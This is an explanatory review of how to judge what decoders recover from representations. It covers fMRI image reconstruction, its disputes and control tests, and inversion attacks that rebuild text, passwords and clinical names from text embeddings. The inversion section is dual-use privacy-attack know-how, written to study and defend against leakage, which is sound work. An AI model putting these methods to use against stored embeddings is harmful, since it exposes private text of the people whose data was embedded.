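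Mayo and colleagues tried to read properties of the photograph from bottlenecks of different sizes. They could read brightness and contrast from very small bottlenecks, and larger ones soon brought no improvement, while the category of the largest object became easier to read as the bottleneck grew. In a bottleneck of 50 numbers, about 16 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. That fits the clusters that Shirakawa and colleagues found, since the centres of 40 clusters differ from each other in at most 39 directions.

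The floor and ceiling help readers interpret scores even without the bottleneck. Brain-Diffuser reaches a CLIP similarity of 0.48 with no brain data at all, so that score is not evidence of partial success. An SSIM of 0.30 is about the best this generator can do, though it may look poor to a reader who doesn't know the ceiling.

### Removing a whole category

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) repeated the cluster test with newer methods and stricter rules in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They used the 12 broad categories, such as animals, in the labels of the NSD photographs. For each category, they removed every photograph containing it from one person's training data, then tested only on photographs that contained it.

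They tested Brain-Diffuser and two later methods, MindEye2 and Brain-IT. The later two also learn from other people's scans, which still included the removed category. An object detector checked whether the decoded picture contained the right object, such as a zebra. The table shows the share of objects it found, averaged over four people and all categories. In the last column, the training data included artificial scans, described below.

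| Method | Category in training | Category removed | Removed, with artificial scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
| MindEye2 | 0.443 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Brain-IT | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.386 |

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost almost four fifths of the objects. Removing the same number of photographs that did not show the category had almost no effect, so having less data was again not the cause. MindEye2's pairwise score in CLIP features fell only from 93.0 to 83.5 per cent, although most of the objects were missing from its pictures.

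Brain-IT kept 63 per cent of its performance, which suggests that the criticism that these methods classify and hallucinate does not apply equally to all of them. Brain-IT could have learned about the missing category from other people's scans, but MindEye2 was also trained on other people's scans and benefited much less.

To create the artificial scans, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict a person's brain response from a photograph. They used it to predict responses to the removed photographs, then added those photographs, paired with the predicted responses, to the decoder's training data. This restored 37 to 87 per cent of the lost performance, depending on the method and the measure.

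The test scans were real and did not change, so they must already have contained information about the missing objects that the translator had not learned to use. A general tendency to draw more animals would not explain the gain. In a check on one person, adding predicted responses to other kinds of photographs recovered 2 per cent of the lost objects. Pairing photographs of the missing category with the wrong responses recovered 12 per cent, and pairing them with the correct responses recovered 64 per cent. Decoders trained with the artificial scans also wrongly drew the category less often than decoders trained on real scans of it.

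The method still needs photographs of the category during training, so it makes the training data more varied but doesn't enable a decoder to handle a category absent from that data. It also helped when no category was missing. Across training sets of 225 to 9,000 photographs, adding the artificial scans helped about as much as doubling the number of real photographs.

### Pictures of what people imagine

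Decoding mental imagery is harder because nobody else can see the imagined picture. In the reconstruction studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, volunteers memorized pictures and recalled them on a cue. The researchers then compared the decoded result with the memorized picture. A mismatch may mean that the decoder failed or that the volunteer imagined something different. The signal is also weaker than during viewing, especially in the early visual areas that carry fine detail.

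*NSD-Imagery* (2025), a benchmark with new scans of the NSD volunteers, takes decoders trained on brain activity from viewing photographs and applies them to activity from imagining photographs. Human raters chose which of two reconstructions better matched the target, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compiled the results from two reports, one of which introduced MIRAGE, a decoder designed for mental imagery.

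| Method | Seen images | Imagined images |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.6% | 52.9% |

MindEye2 is among the best methods for seen images but loses 26 points on imagined ones, while the simpler Brain-Diffuser loses only 6. The imagined scores also include concept words, which have no seen version, but leaving these out still gives MindEye2 a loss of about 25.5 points. Takagi and Nishimoto's method did not differ significantly from guessing in either condition.

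The raters' second option was a picture that the same method had decoded from a different brain pattern. Both options benefited equally from the decoder's prior, so any reliable advantage over 50 per cent must come from the brain signal. MIRAGE's 78.3 per cent is good evidence that it extracts some information from mental imagery. That information could be quite coarse, because there were only 18 targets and they included both simple shapes and complex scenes.

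Zhang and colleagues propose a way to measure how coarse it is. Let $S$ be any similarity score, $\hat I(x)$ the picture decoded from scan $x$, and $I$ the target. The neural dependence is the drop in score when the method receives a scan from another trial:

$$\Lambda=\mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat I(x),I)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat I(x_{\text{other}}),I)\big].$$

A decoder that recognizes only the category gets a positive score if the other trial can have any different target, but zero if the other target comes from the same category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on new data.

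They also checked ten imagery studies against a list of ten items worth reporting. No study reported all ten items in a form readers could check. None reported a recovery check where one applied, and none analysed how similar its training and test images were, although the authors could still do both with existing data.

### A dispute over imagined photographs

One of the ten studies is disputed. Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported in 2024 that they could reconstruct natural photographs that volunteers had imagined, with a pairwise accuracy of about 75 per cent, against 50 per cent for iCNN. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues reanalysed the study with its published code in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025). They found that its main figures showed reconstructions from only one volunteer, which looked better than the others'. They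 also found that the code gave poorer results on images missing from the paper, even for that volunteer.

The reanalysis also tested the study's main innovation, a sampling step meant to explore different images compatible with the brain signal. The step added so little randomness that the pictures before and after it were nearly identical. It therefore did not show which details the signal left undetermined.

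Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima defend their evaluation in an *FAQ (English)*. They say they ran iCNN with its developers' own code and decoded features, and scored each method with the similarity measure it was built on to be fair to both. The reanalysis calls this choice of measures circular. They left out human ratings because the results depend on the raters, and say they had prepared such a test but the reviewers did not ask for it. The answers cover the comparison with iCNN, but not the choice of examples or the inactive sampling step.

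### How a brain differs from a frozen encoder

A frozen encoder gives the same embedding each time it processes the same image, but a brain's response varies. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) shows scans of two people who each saw the same photographs three times, and the responses differ both between the people and between viewings. Otsuka and colleagues estimate that the noise in Deeprecon is about five times the signal. Researchers average repeated scans to reduce the noise, but averaging three scans with independent noise lowers its standard deviation by only 42 per cent.

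Researchers can also run an encoder on as many images as they like. Encoding a million more photographs takes only computing time, while NSD needed 30 to 40 hours per person to cover at most 10,000. To test whether an embedding records the grass behind a cow, a researcher can encode a picture of a cow on a beach within seconds, but the same test on a person requires another scanning session. A re-encoding check would also require another session, because the volunteer would have to look at the decoded picture. A model that predicts brain responses, like the one Kim and colleagues used, could replace the volunteer but would add its own errors.

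A decoder such as RCDM needs no translator because it receives the embedding directly. If a detail is missing from a picture decoded from the brain, the brain may not have represented it, the scanner may not have measured it, the translator may have lost it, or the generator may have replaced it. If the picture is decoded from a frozen encoder, only the encoder and the decoder can be responsible.

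## What do inversion attacks on text embeddings prove about retained information?

A text encoder usually reduces a passage to a pooled vector, called an embedding, and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. Search tools and chatbots keep large databases of these vectors, and many operators assume that nobody can read the text from them. Security researchers test this assumption with inversion attacks, which try to recover the text from its vector.

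A decoded sentence is easier to check than a decoded picture because every word is either right or wrong. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. From the sentence's embedding, the program first produced a version in which he was born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. These details are as plausible as the real ones, just as a collar that a diffusion decoder adds to a terrier might be, but comparing them with the original shows that they are wrong. By the fourth round, the program reproduced the sentence exactly.

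If a decoder recovers a text that nobody could have predicted, the words must have come from the embedding. Exact recovery therefore sets a lower bound on what the embedding retains. A failed attack doesn't show that the information is missing, since a better decoder might recover the text from the same vector.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

The program, Vec2Text, uses two language models of about 235 million parameters each. The first generates a guess $x^{(0)}$ from the target embedding $e$. The program embeds this guess with the encoder $\phi$ to get $\hat e^{(0)}=\phi(x^{(0)})$. The second model, the corrector, takes both embeddings, their difference $e-\hat e^{(0)}$ and the text of the guess, and generates a new version. The program embeds that version, compares it with the target and repeats the correction for up to 50 rounds. It can also carry several candidate texts from round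 to round, keeping those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

Morris and colleagues ran the first model on the embeddings of millions of passages and embedded its guesses. They then trained the corrector to turn each guess into the true passage. They only had to send texts to the encoder and read the vectors it returned, so the method also works on commercial encoders whose weights are secret.

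The table shows the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly. A token is a word or part of a word. GTR is an openly available encoder built for search, and ada-002 is a commercial encoder from OpenAI.

| Encoder and text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0.0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
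| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Two earlier decoders recovered none of the GTR texts from the same embeddings. The embeddings contained the missing words, but those decoders had not learned to extract them. Before Vec2Text, a researcher could have wrongly concluded from their failure that GTR keeps only the gist of a passage.

Most of the improvement came from re-embedding. In a separate test without multiple candidates, a corrector that received the embedding of its latest guess recovered 52.0 per cent of the texts, compared with 4.2 per cent for a corrector that did not receive it. The first guess hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, the program had recovered 50.0 per cent of the texts starting from random tokens and 51.6 per cent starting from the first model's guess. The extra queries reveal how the encoder responds to the program's own guesses, but all the information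 about the hidden text still comes from $e$, so the queries do not weaken the conclusion about the embedding.

Morris and colleagues also inverted GTR embeddings of 32-token clinical notes, in which earlier researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones. Although the inverter had trained on Wikipedia, it recovered 26 per cent of the notes exactly and 89 per cent of the full names. The names are the better evidence of retained information, because a language model may predict that an intubated infant is on a ventilator, but it cannot predict an invented name from the rest of the note. Some recovered names were slightly wrong, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson", and a reader without the original would not have noticed.

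### How many bits must the embedding supply?

An exact match proves more about what the embedding retained when the text was hard to predict. Given a language model that assigns text $x$ a probability $p(x)$, singling out $x$ takes another $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. If a decoder contains a good language model, the embedding only has to supply these bits, because the decoder's prior supplies the rest.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic estimate that printed English carries about 1 bit per character. A random string of letters and spaces carries 4.8 bits per character. The table applies these rates to 34-character texts, the length of the question "What are the symptoms of diabetes?"

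| Text of 34 characters | Bits |
|---|---|
| One of 50,000 equally likely health questions | 16 |
| Ordinary English | 34 |
| Random letters and spaces | 162 |

The first row assumes a collection with 100 question templates, each of which can name any of 500 illnesses.

Now imagine a crude encoder that can return only $2^{40}$ different embeddings. A decoder that gives one text per embedding can recover at most $2^{40}$ texts, or about a trillion. That is ample for 50,000 health questions, so the decoder could get every one of them right. But there are about $2^{162}$ random strings of this length, and the share it could recover is at most

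$$\frac{2^{40}}{2^{162}}=2^{-122},$$

which is practically zero. A perfect score on the health questions would prove that the embedding holds 16 bits about the text, while a perfect score on the random strings would prove that it holds 162.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for Vec2Text. Zhong and colleagues measured about 3.7 bits per token for a large language model on amateur fiction. At that rate, a 32-token text takes about 118 bits, and recovering 92 per cent of such texts requires roughly 109 bits on average. Thirty-two tokens drawn at random from that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 would take 543 bits. The estimate for ordinary text is loose, because Wikipedia differs from fiction and a short passage gives the model little context. Still, GTR's 768 numbers occupy 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision, so 32 tokens of ordinary text need only about 1 per cent of the space.

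Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the prior's contribution directly. They adjusted one input vector of a frozen language model until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. After subtracting what the model could predict without the vector, they found that the vector had added the same amount of information in both cases, to within 7 per cent. The vector therefore had a roughly fixed capacity in bits, and the book passage could be longer because the model could predict part of it without the vector. They optimized each vector for its own text, so the experiment shows how much a vector can hold, not how much an ordinary encoder puts into it.

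### The 2025 reproduction: short texts and passwords

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the Vec2Text experiments with the inverters that Morris and colleagues released. They recovered 94.0 per cent of the 32-token GTR texts, slightly more than in the original experiments.

The inverter that recovered 60.9 per cent of short texts from their ada-002 embeddings was not available, so the test used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 4.8 per cent. The encoder and the source of the texts were the same, so the drop almost certainly came from the inverter. Judging by the second inverter alone would badly underestimate how much information ada-002 embeddings retain.

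Seputis and colleagues also tested 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three strengths. From ada-002 embeddings, the inverter recovered 36 per cent of the easy passwords, 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones, although it had not been adapted to passwords. The 4 per cent may be weaker evidence of retained information than it seems, because the hard group includes both random strings like "5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI" and strings like "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", which is mostly ordinary words. Seputis and colleagues do not report which kind the inverter recovered. Random strings would be the better evidence because they are much harder to guess. Sixteen random letters and digits take about 95 bits, while a first name followed by two digits takes about 17 if there are 1,000 likely names.

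The GTR inverter recovered no passwords, not even easy ones. It was trained on 32-token passages, but an easy password has three or four tokens, so this failure reveals little about GTR's embeddings.

### Do noise and rounding remove the text?

Operators want embeddings that still work for search but resist inversion. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in GTR's embeddings. Search quality fell by about 2 per cent, while BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the reconstructed text shares with the original, fell to 13 per cent of its value without noise. With ten times as much noise, search also stopped working.

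Seputis and colleagues confirmed this pattern and got a similar effect by rounding each number to 8 bits. Search results hardly changed on any of their five datasets, but BLEU fell from 59 to 19 on a collection of arguments and from 36 to 27 on the least affected dataset.

Vec2Text evidently relies on small differences between embeddings, much like the trace of the beach in the sixth decimal place. But the altered vectors could still contain the text. A rounded GTR embedding has 6,144 bits, about 50 times what 32 tokens of ordinary text need. For the noisy version, suppose that the original embedding has length 1, so its numbers have a typical size of 0.036. The noise then leaves room for at most

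$$\frac{768}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1/768}{0.01^2}\right)\approx 1{,}460\ \text{bits},$$

which is still about 12 times as much as the text needs. The encoder may not arrange its information so that it survives the noise, but nobody can tell from these experiments, because the inverter had trained only on unaltered embeddings. Both teams warn that an attacker could adapt the inverter to the defence.

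### Attacks that need less access

Vec2Text needs a separate inverter for each encoder and a great many training passages. ZSinvert, a 2025 method, searches for a matching text without an encoder-specific inverter. It also sends the encoder fewer queries and recovers key information about the original text's meaning.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, also do without a trained inverter. A general language model proposes the next token, and their program ranks each candidate text $i$ by

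$$S_i=Z(y_i)+c\,Z(\cos_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the language model's score for the candidate, $\cos_i$ is the similarity between the candidate's estimated embedding and the target, and $Z$ puts the two on a common scale. The weight $c$ grows as the program gets better at estimating embeddings. The formula separates the decoder's prior, in the first term, from the evidence from the embedding, in the second.

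On web passages encoded with GTR, the reconstructed texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to the target but scored only 11 out of 100 for matching words and word pairs. Vec2Text, trained for comparison on just 1,000 unrelated texts, scored 2.6. It had recovered 92 per cent of texts exactly after training on 5 million Wikipedia passages. The two Vec2Text tests used different texts but the same encoder, which is another reason not to treat a failed inversion as proof that information is missing.

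*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) replaces the correction loop with a text diffusion model. The model takes the embedding as an extra input and fills in a fully masked passage. It never re-embeds its output, so it is the closest text counterpart of an image decoder such as RCDM.

*Embedding Inference Attack*, a comparison published in 2026, finds that existing methods require access to either the encoder itself or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. It covers both ALGEN, which aligns one encoder's embeddings with another's, and Zero2Text.

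An attack can also reveal private facts without recovering the wording. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who has 8,000 leaked texts with their embeddings but cannot query the encoder. They trained a substitute encoder to imitate the real one and used its embeddings to help train a decoder. The decoded texts shared few word sequences with the originals, but in a test on clinical notes, the attack identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80 to 99 per cent accuracy.

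Inferring an attribute such as a person's sex from an embedding shows leakage of meaning, which needs a different baseline from exact recovery. Always guessing the more common sex is right at least half of the time without the embedding, so only accuracy above that level is evidence about what the embedding retains. The chance of guessing a long, unusual text exactly is negligible.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

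Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Category | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR |
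|---|---|---|---|
| Health instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health instructions are prompts written for a chatbot, not medical records, and many may follow stock patterns. If so, each one takes fewer bits to specify, and the inverter could recover more of them from embeddings that hold no more information. The gap between 47.4 and 24.5 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the encoder retains more information about health. Recovery fell by 3 to 6 points when the general instructions were paraphrased, perhaps because the new wording was less probable under the language model. Elaasar and Lopes caution that their experiment cannot separate such causes.

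GTR's low figures also show how loose a lower bound can be. This study used only five rounds of correction and a single candidate, and its inverter was trained on longer passages, from a different source, than the inverter that reached 92 per cent.

Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with shuffled embeddings, so they cannot measure how much the language model contributed to the results. This matters less for exact matches than for their measure of similarity in meaning. An inverter that ignored the embedding would match very few of the 800 health instructions, so an exact-match rate of 47.4 per cent requires information from the embedding. The similarity score was above 87 out of 100 for every encoder and every kind of prose, but two unrelated questions with the same template might also score well.

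### What carries over to images

An image decoder could use the same correction loop by decoding a picture, re-encoding it, comparing the result with the target embedding and adjusting the picture. Feedback raised exact recovery of text from 4.2 to 52.0 per cent, so it might also help an image decoder recover details that it misses in a single pass, such as the lettering on street signs that a diffusion decoder failed to reproduce from DINOv2's features.

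Unpredictable content can also help test image embeddings. Suppose that each test photograph includes a sign with five random letters. There are about 12 million possible signs, and the decoder's prior can't predict which one is right. If the decoder drew the correct letters in nearly every photograph, the embeddings would have to hold roughly 24 bits of information about the sign.

Exact matching does not carry over from text to images, because a decoded photograph will almost never agree with the original in every pixel. Researchers instead have to choose a measure of similarity and decide how similar the two images must be for the reconstruction to count as a success.

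A matching embedding is also weaker evidence of recovery for images than for text. Earlier researchers had constructed pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common, but Morris and colleagues found no sign that such collisions affected their results. They could therefore assume that a short text was the original if its embedding matched the target perfectly. A pooled image embedding of 2,048 numbers holds 32,768 bits at 16-bit precision, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels typically takes several hundred thousand bits even after lossless compression. Many photographs must therefore share an embedding, so a perfect match would not show that the loop had found the original.

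## Which tests tell encoded content from the decoder's inventions?

A decoded picture is good evidence about an embedding only if the decoder would probably have drawn something else from a different embedding. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure this with a likelihood ratio. Let $T$ mean that the picture reflects its target, for example a detail that the embedding really contains, and let $C$ mean that the picture looks convincing. The ratio is

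$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{\Pr(C\mid T)}{\Pr(C\mid \text{not }T)}.$$

The odds of $T$ after seeing the picture equal the odds before seeing it times this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the picture is no evidence about $T$.

If the test is whether a picture looks real, a picture that reflects its target might pass with probability 0.95 and one invented by a diffusion model with probability 0.90. The ratio is about 1.06, so a pass would raise the probability that the picture is faithful from 50 per cent to 51. If the test is whether someone can use the picture to pick the right photograph out of 100 that are hard to tell apart, a faithful picture might pass with probability 0.9 and an invented one with probability 0.01. The ratio is then 90, so a pass would raise the probability from 50 per cent to almost 99. Kamitani and Shirakawa chose these numbers as illustrations. Faithful pictures pass both tests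 at similar rates, so nearly all the difference comes from how often invented pictures pass.

### Why polishing adds nothing and selection does harm

A decoder receives an embedding $z$ and some random noise. Its picture $\hat x$ therefore cannot reveal more about the original photograph $x$ than $z$ does. The data-processing inequality states this as

$$I(x;\hat x)\le I(x;z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Sharpening the picture or raising its resolution cannot increase the right-hand side. A better decoder can lose less of what $z$ contains, as Vec2Text did with text embeddings, but it cannot add to it.

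The inequality holds only if the reconstruction's information about the photograph comes entirely from the model's internal state. This condition fails if the decoder was trained on the test photograph, or if a researcher compares several samples with the original and keeps the closest.

Choosing the best sample weakens the evidence even if nobody looks at the original. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's running example, a convincing picture appears one time in 50 when the target is absent, and nine times in ten when it is present, so the ratio is 45. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows the best, the chance of a convincing result without the target becomes

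$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{50}\Big)^{20}\approx 0.33,$$

and the ratio falls to about 2.7. A viewer may think the evidence is far stronger, because the picture looks like a lucky hit among a million or more possible pictures. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this overestimate phantom evidence. On a logarithmic scale, it is the gap between the ratio the viewer assumes and the real one.

A large gallery provides less evidence than its size suggests, because examples from one decoder tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, a thousand examples provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the number of samples and the selection rule before the evaluation, and drawing the published examples at random.

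### Circular scores

A score can also be too generous because it measures what the decoder optimized. Shirakawa and colleagues demonstrated this with the disputed method for reconstructing imagined photographs, which adjusts a picture until its features match those predicted from a brain scan. They tested it on ten natural images, using CLIP features alone. The reconstructions scored about 75 per cent in pairwise identification based on CLIP features, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to near chance when pixel correlation decided which image was closer. The pictures also looked very different from their targets.

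The 75 per cent may reflect real information in the scans, because the predicted features had to resemble those of the right image. But they already did so before the program made a picture with them, and the CLIP score then measured the same features again. The low pixel correlation shows that the high CLIP score was not evidence of visual likeness. It does not show that the scans lacked information, because pixel correlation is a harsh test of a picture that conveys only general meaning. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who also co-wrote the reanalysis, use this case as a main example.

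The remedy is to score pictures with a measure that was not used to train the decoder or to search for the picture. The decoders of representation autoencoders, for example, are trained with LPIPS, so a good LPIPS score is weak evidence that their pictures resemble the originals.

### Null controls

A null control measures how often the procedure succeeds without the right input. For a frozen encoder, researchers give the trained decoder the embedding of another photograph, start from the same noise, and score the result against the original photograph. For a world model, they use the latent from the same step of a different rollout. The control has to include every step after decoding, such as choosing the best of five samples, because that kind of selection has produced convincing pictures even from shuffled brain scans.

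Zhang and colleagues also express their neural dependence, the drop in score with the wrong input, as a share of the above-chance score:

$$\frac{S_{\text{real}}-S_{\text{null}}}{S_{\text{real}}-S_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Suppose a similarity score is 0.80 with the right embeddings and 0.50 by chance. If embeddings from other categories give 0.50, the share is 100 per cent. If embeddings of other photographs in the same category give 0.74, the share is 20 per cent, because category information alone was enough for most of the score above chance.

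Even when the share within a category is large, the decoder may have invented some details. If an embedding records a terrier's pose, swapping embeddings will lower the score even if the decoder invented the collar. The two photographs must also differ in the detail being tested. Swapping the embeddings of two cows that both stand on grass can't test whether the embeddings encode the grass.

Another control is to retrain the decoder on shuffled pairs of embeddings and photographs. The retrained decoder learns to ignore its input, so its pictures show what the prior can produce alone. An all-zero embedding can serve the same purpose if the decoder was trained with zeros, as RoboJEPA's was. For other decoders, zeros are off-distribution, so a bad picture would be little evidence about the prior.

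### Recovery and re-encoding

A recovery check, like the middle row of V-JEPA 2-AC's pictures, shows what the decoder cannot draw, and therefore the best we can expect from its other pictures.

Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, used a similar check to correct their first impression. They fed pictures of faces into a language model and trained a diffusion decoder on its internal states. The decoded pictures showed a blurred facial outline that seemed to come from those states. But the decoder produced clear faces from the image codes that entered the language model, and only noise from the states inside it. Yu and colleagues concluded that the outline may have come from the decoder's prior, which is plausible because every training picture was a face. They also concluded that the states contain almost no recoverable visual information. This is less certain, because inversions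 of text embeddings have often failed only because the decoder was not good enough.

Passing a recovery check proves less than failing one. A decoder can reproduce a typical photograph correctly by guessing what the embedding leaves out.

Re-encoding a generated picture and comparing the result with the original representation shows whether the decoder uses its input. RCDM passed this check almost perfectly for self-supervised encoders. However, the check can't detect invented details that don't affect the encoder's output.

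Iagaru and colleagues give two examples that use downsampling in place of the encoder. In the first, they altered intact buildings in an image, and downsampling removed almost all trace of the change. No decoder could tell from the small image whether the buildings were damaged, so re-encoding could not expose a wrong guess. In the second, they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, but the houses only became blurred because part of their structure survives downsampling. A decoder that left the houses out would fail the re-encoding check.

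Re-encoding is also circular if the decoder searched for a picture with a matching embedding. The match then shows that the search worked, but it isn't independent evidence for the picture's details.

### Untrained encoders and retrained decoders

A detailed reconstruction does not show that training taught the encoder to keep that detail. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained decoders for convolutional networks with random weights and got better reconstructions from them than from a network trained to classify images. They suggest that training discards what classification doesn't need and stores the rest in a form that is harder to invert.

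To separate training from architecture, researchers can fit a new decoder to an untrained copy of the encoder. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine ImageNet networks, one layer at a time. They measured how much of the variation in a small patch of a layer's input a decoder could recover from the layer's output:

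$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Here $X$ is the input patch and $\hat X$ is its reconstruction. Subtracting the random encoder's $R^2$ from the trained encoder's gives the part due to training. This difference varied between architectures, so training does not consistently preserve or destroy detail.

Spiridonov and colleagues studied single layers because reconstructing a whole image mixes the effects of every layer with the decoder's prior. They mostly used linear decoders. Larger decoders often recovered more, so the scores are lower bounds on the information that can be recovered. Still, the widest decoder and the linear one ranked the trained encoder and the random, untrained one in the same order in 18 of 20 cases. An untrained encoder is a useful baseline for the effect of training but not a null control, because its embeddings can contain a great deal about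 the image.

Changing the decoder's training data tests the prior more directly. For the encoder that gives every cow the same embedding, retraining the decoder on equal numbers of cows on grass and sand should lower the share of samples with grass from 90 per cent to about half. If a particular cow's embedding does encode grass, its samples should still show grass.

Shirakawa and colleagues describe an early brain-decoding experiment in which Miyawaki and colleagues trained decoders on only 400 random black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 squares. The decoders then reconstructed crosses and letters from brain scans of volunteers looking at them. Random patterns contain no regularity that would favour a cross or a letter, so the shapes must have come from the scans.

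Such a prior is not available for photographs, and two decoders trained on different photographs may still share a bias, since both will have learned, for instance, that unsupported objects fall. A detail may also disappear with a new decoder because that decoder failed to learn how the detail was encoded, so the recovery check has to be repeated for each decoder.

### Matched pairs

Unusual inputs, such as a cow on a beach, work as tests because the prior's best guess about them is wrong. A matched pair of inputs that differ in only one feature makes the test more precise. Bordes and colleagues made such pairs by removing a photograph's colour or changing its scale before encoding it. Starting both decodings from the same noise keeps random variation from looking like an effect of the feature.

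Researchers can measure both parts of the likelihood ratio with a set of image pairs. Suppose they edit 20 photographs of cows to make two versions of each, one with the cow on sand and one with it on grass. If the decoder draws sand for 19 of the sand versions and one of the grass versions, it is 19 times as likely to draw sand when the cow stands on sand as when it stands on grass. If it draws sand equally often for both, the sand in its pictures is not evidence about the background.

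Editing can introduce other differences. A pasted beach may have a visible edge around the cow, and the encoder may record the edge as well as the sand. Rendering both versions from a three-dimensional scene avoids this problem, although rendered images may differ from those the decoder was trained on.

### Identification and direct probes

The ratio of 90 in the opening example depends on the 99 wrong photographs, called distractors. Suppose a decoder recovers only the category. If all 100 photographs belong to the same category, its picture will be matched to the right one with probability 0.01. If only ten, including the right one, do, the probability is 0.1 and the ratio falls from 90 to 9. If every photograph has a different category, the match is always correct, so it is no evidence of finer detail.

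Pairwise tests are especially easy to pass. In their test with held-out clusters, Shirakawa and colleagues often found pairwise accuracy above chance even though the predictions missed the right cluster. Scores also depend on who or what does the matching. According to Zhang and colleagues, human raters matched iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures correctly in 66 per cent of pairwise trials, while an automatic test with CLIP gave 42 per cent for the same pictures. Papers should therefore report the number of distractors, the rule for choosing them and the measure of similarity with any identification score.

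A probe is often a better way to test for a single feature than a picture. It is a small network or linear map trained to predict the feature from frozen embeddings. Probes can rely on correlations, such as the one between cows and grass, so matched pairs are good test data for them as well. A probe also needs a control trained on shuffled labels.

A simple probe can miss information that is present, while a large one can compute much of the answer itself. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show the first problem in a CartPole simulation. They passed the physical state through an invertible nonlinear function, which removes no information. Linear probes then recovered the state poorly, but nonlinear ones recovered it perfectly.

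Probes of encoded observations also miss errors in a world model's predictions. In another version, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the planner the exact current state and added noise to the predicted transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly while the reward fell. Researchers have to probe the imagined latents to learn about a rollout.

### Testing one claim

Suppose a world model predicts a rollout that begins with a robot arm holding a cup above a table. The planned actions open the gripper halfway through, and the last decoded frame shows the cup on the table. Someone says the rollout shows the robot dropping the cup.

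The remark could mean that the last imagined latent encodes a fallen cup, that the cup would really fall, or that the planner takes the fall into account. A picture is the most direct evidence for the first meaning, but even then, the decoder may have been trained on so many examples of cups falling from open grippers that it draws a fallen cup whenever the gripper is open.

To test this, researchers need episodes in which the gripper opens and the cup stays up. They could put a hook behind the arm and, using the same arm movements, record 50 episodes in which the cup falls and 50 in which its handle catches on the hook. The decoder should train on other episodes, half of each kind. Before decoding, the researchers decide what counts as a drop and how many samples to draw. Someone who doesn't know in which episodes the cup fell then judges all the samples.

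The recovery check comes first. If the decoder cannot distinguish fallen from hanging cups in the encodings of real final frames, the team needs a better decoder before continuing. The table shows the remaining tests.

| Test | If the latent encodes a fallen cup | If the decoder supplies the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the last imagined latent from both kinds of episode | Drops appear mainly where the cup falls | Drops appear equally often in both |
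| Exchange only the last latent between a falling and a hanging episode | The cup moves with the exchanged latent | The cup stays where the neighbouring latents suggest |
| Retrain the decoder with hanging cups nine times as common | The drop remains | The drop becomes rare |
| Re-encode the picture, and a copy edited to show a hanging cup | The original lands closer to the imagined latent | Both land about equally close |
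| Probe the imagined latent for the cup's height | The predicted height is near the table | The probe does no better than its shuffled control |

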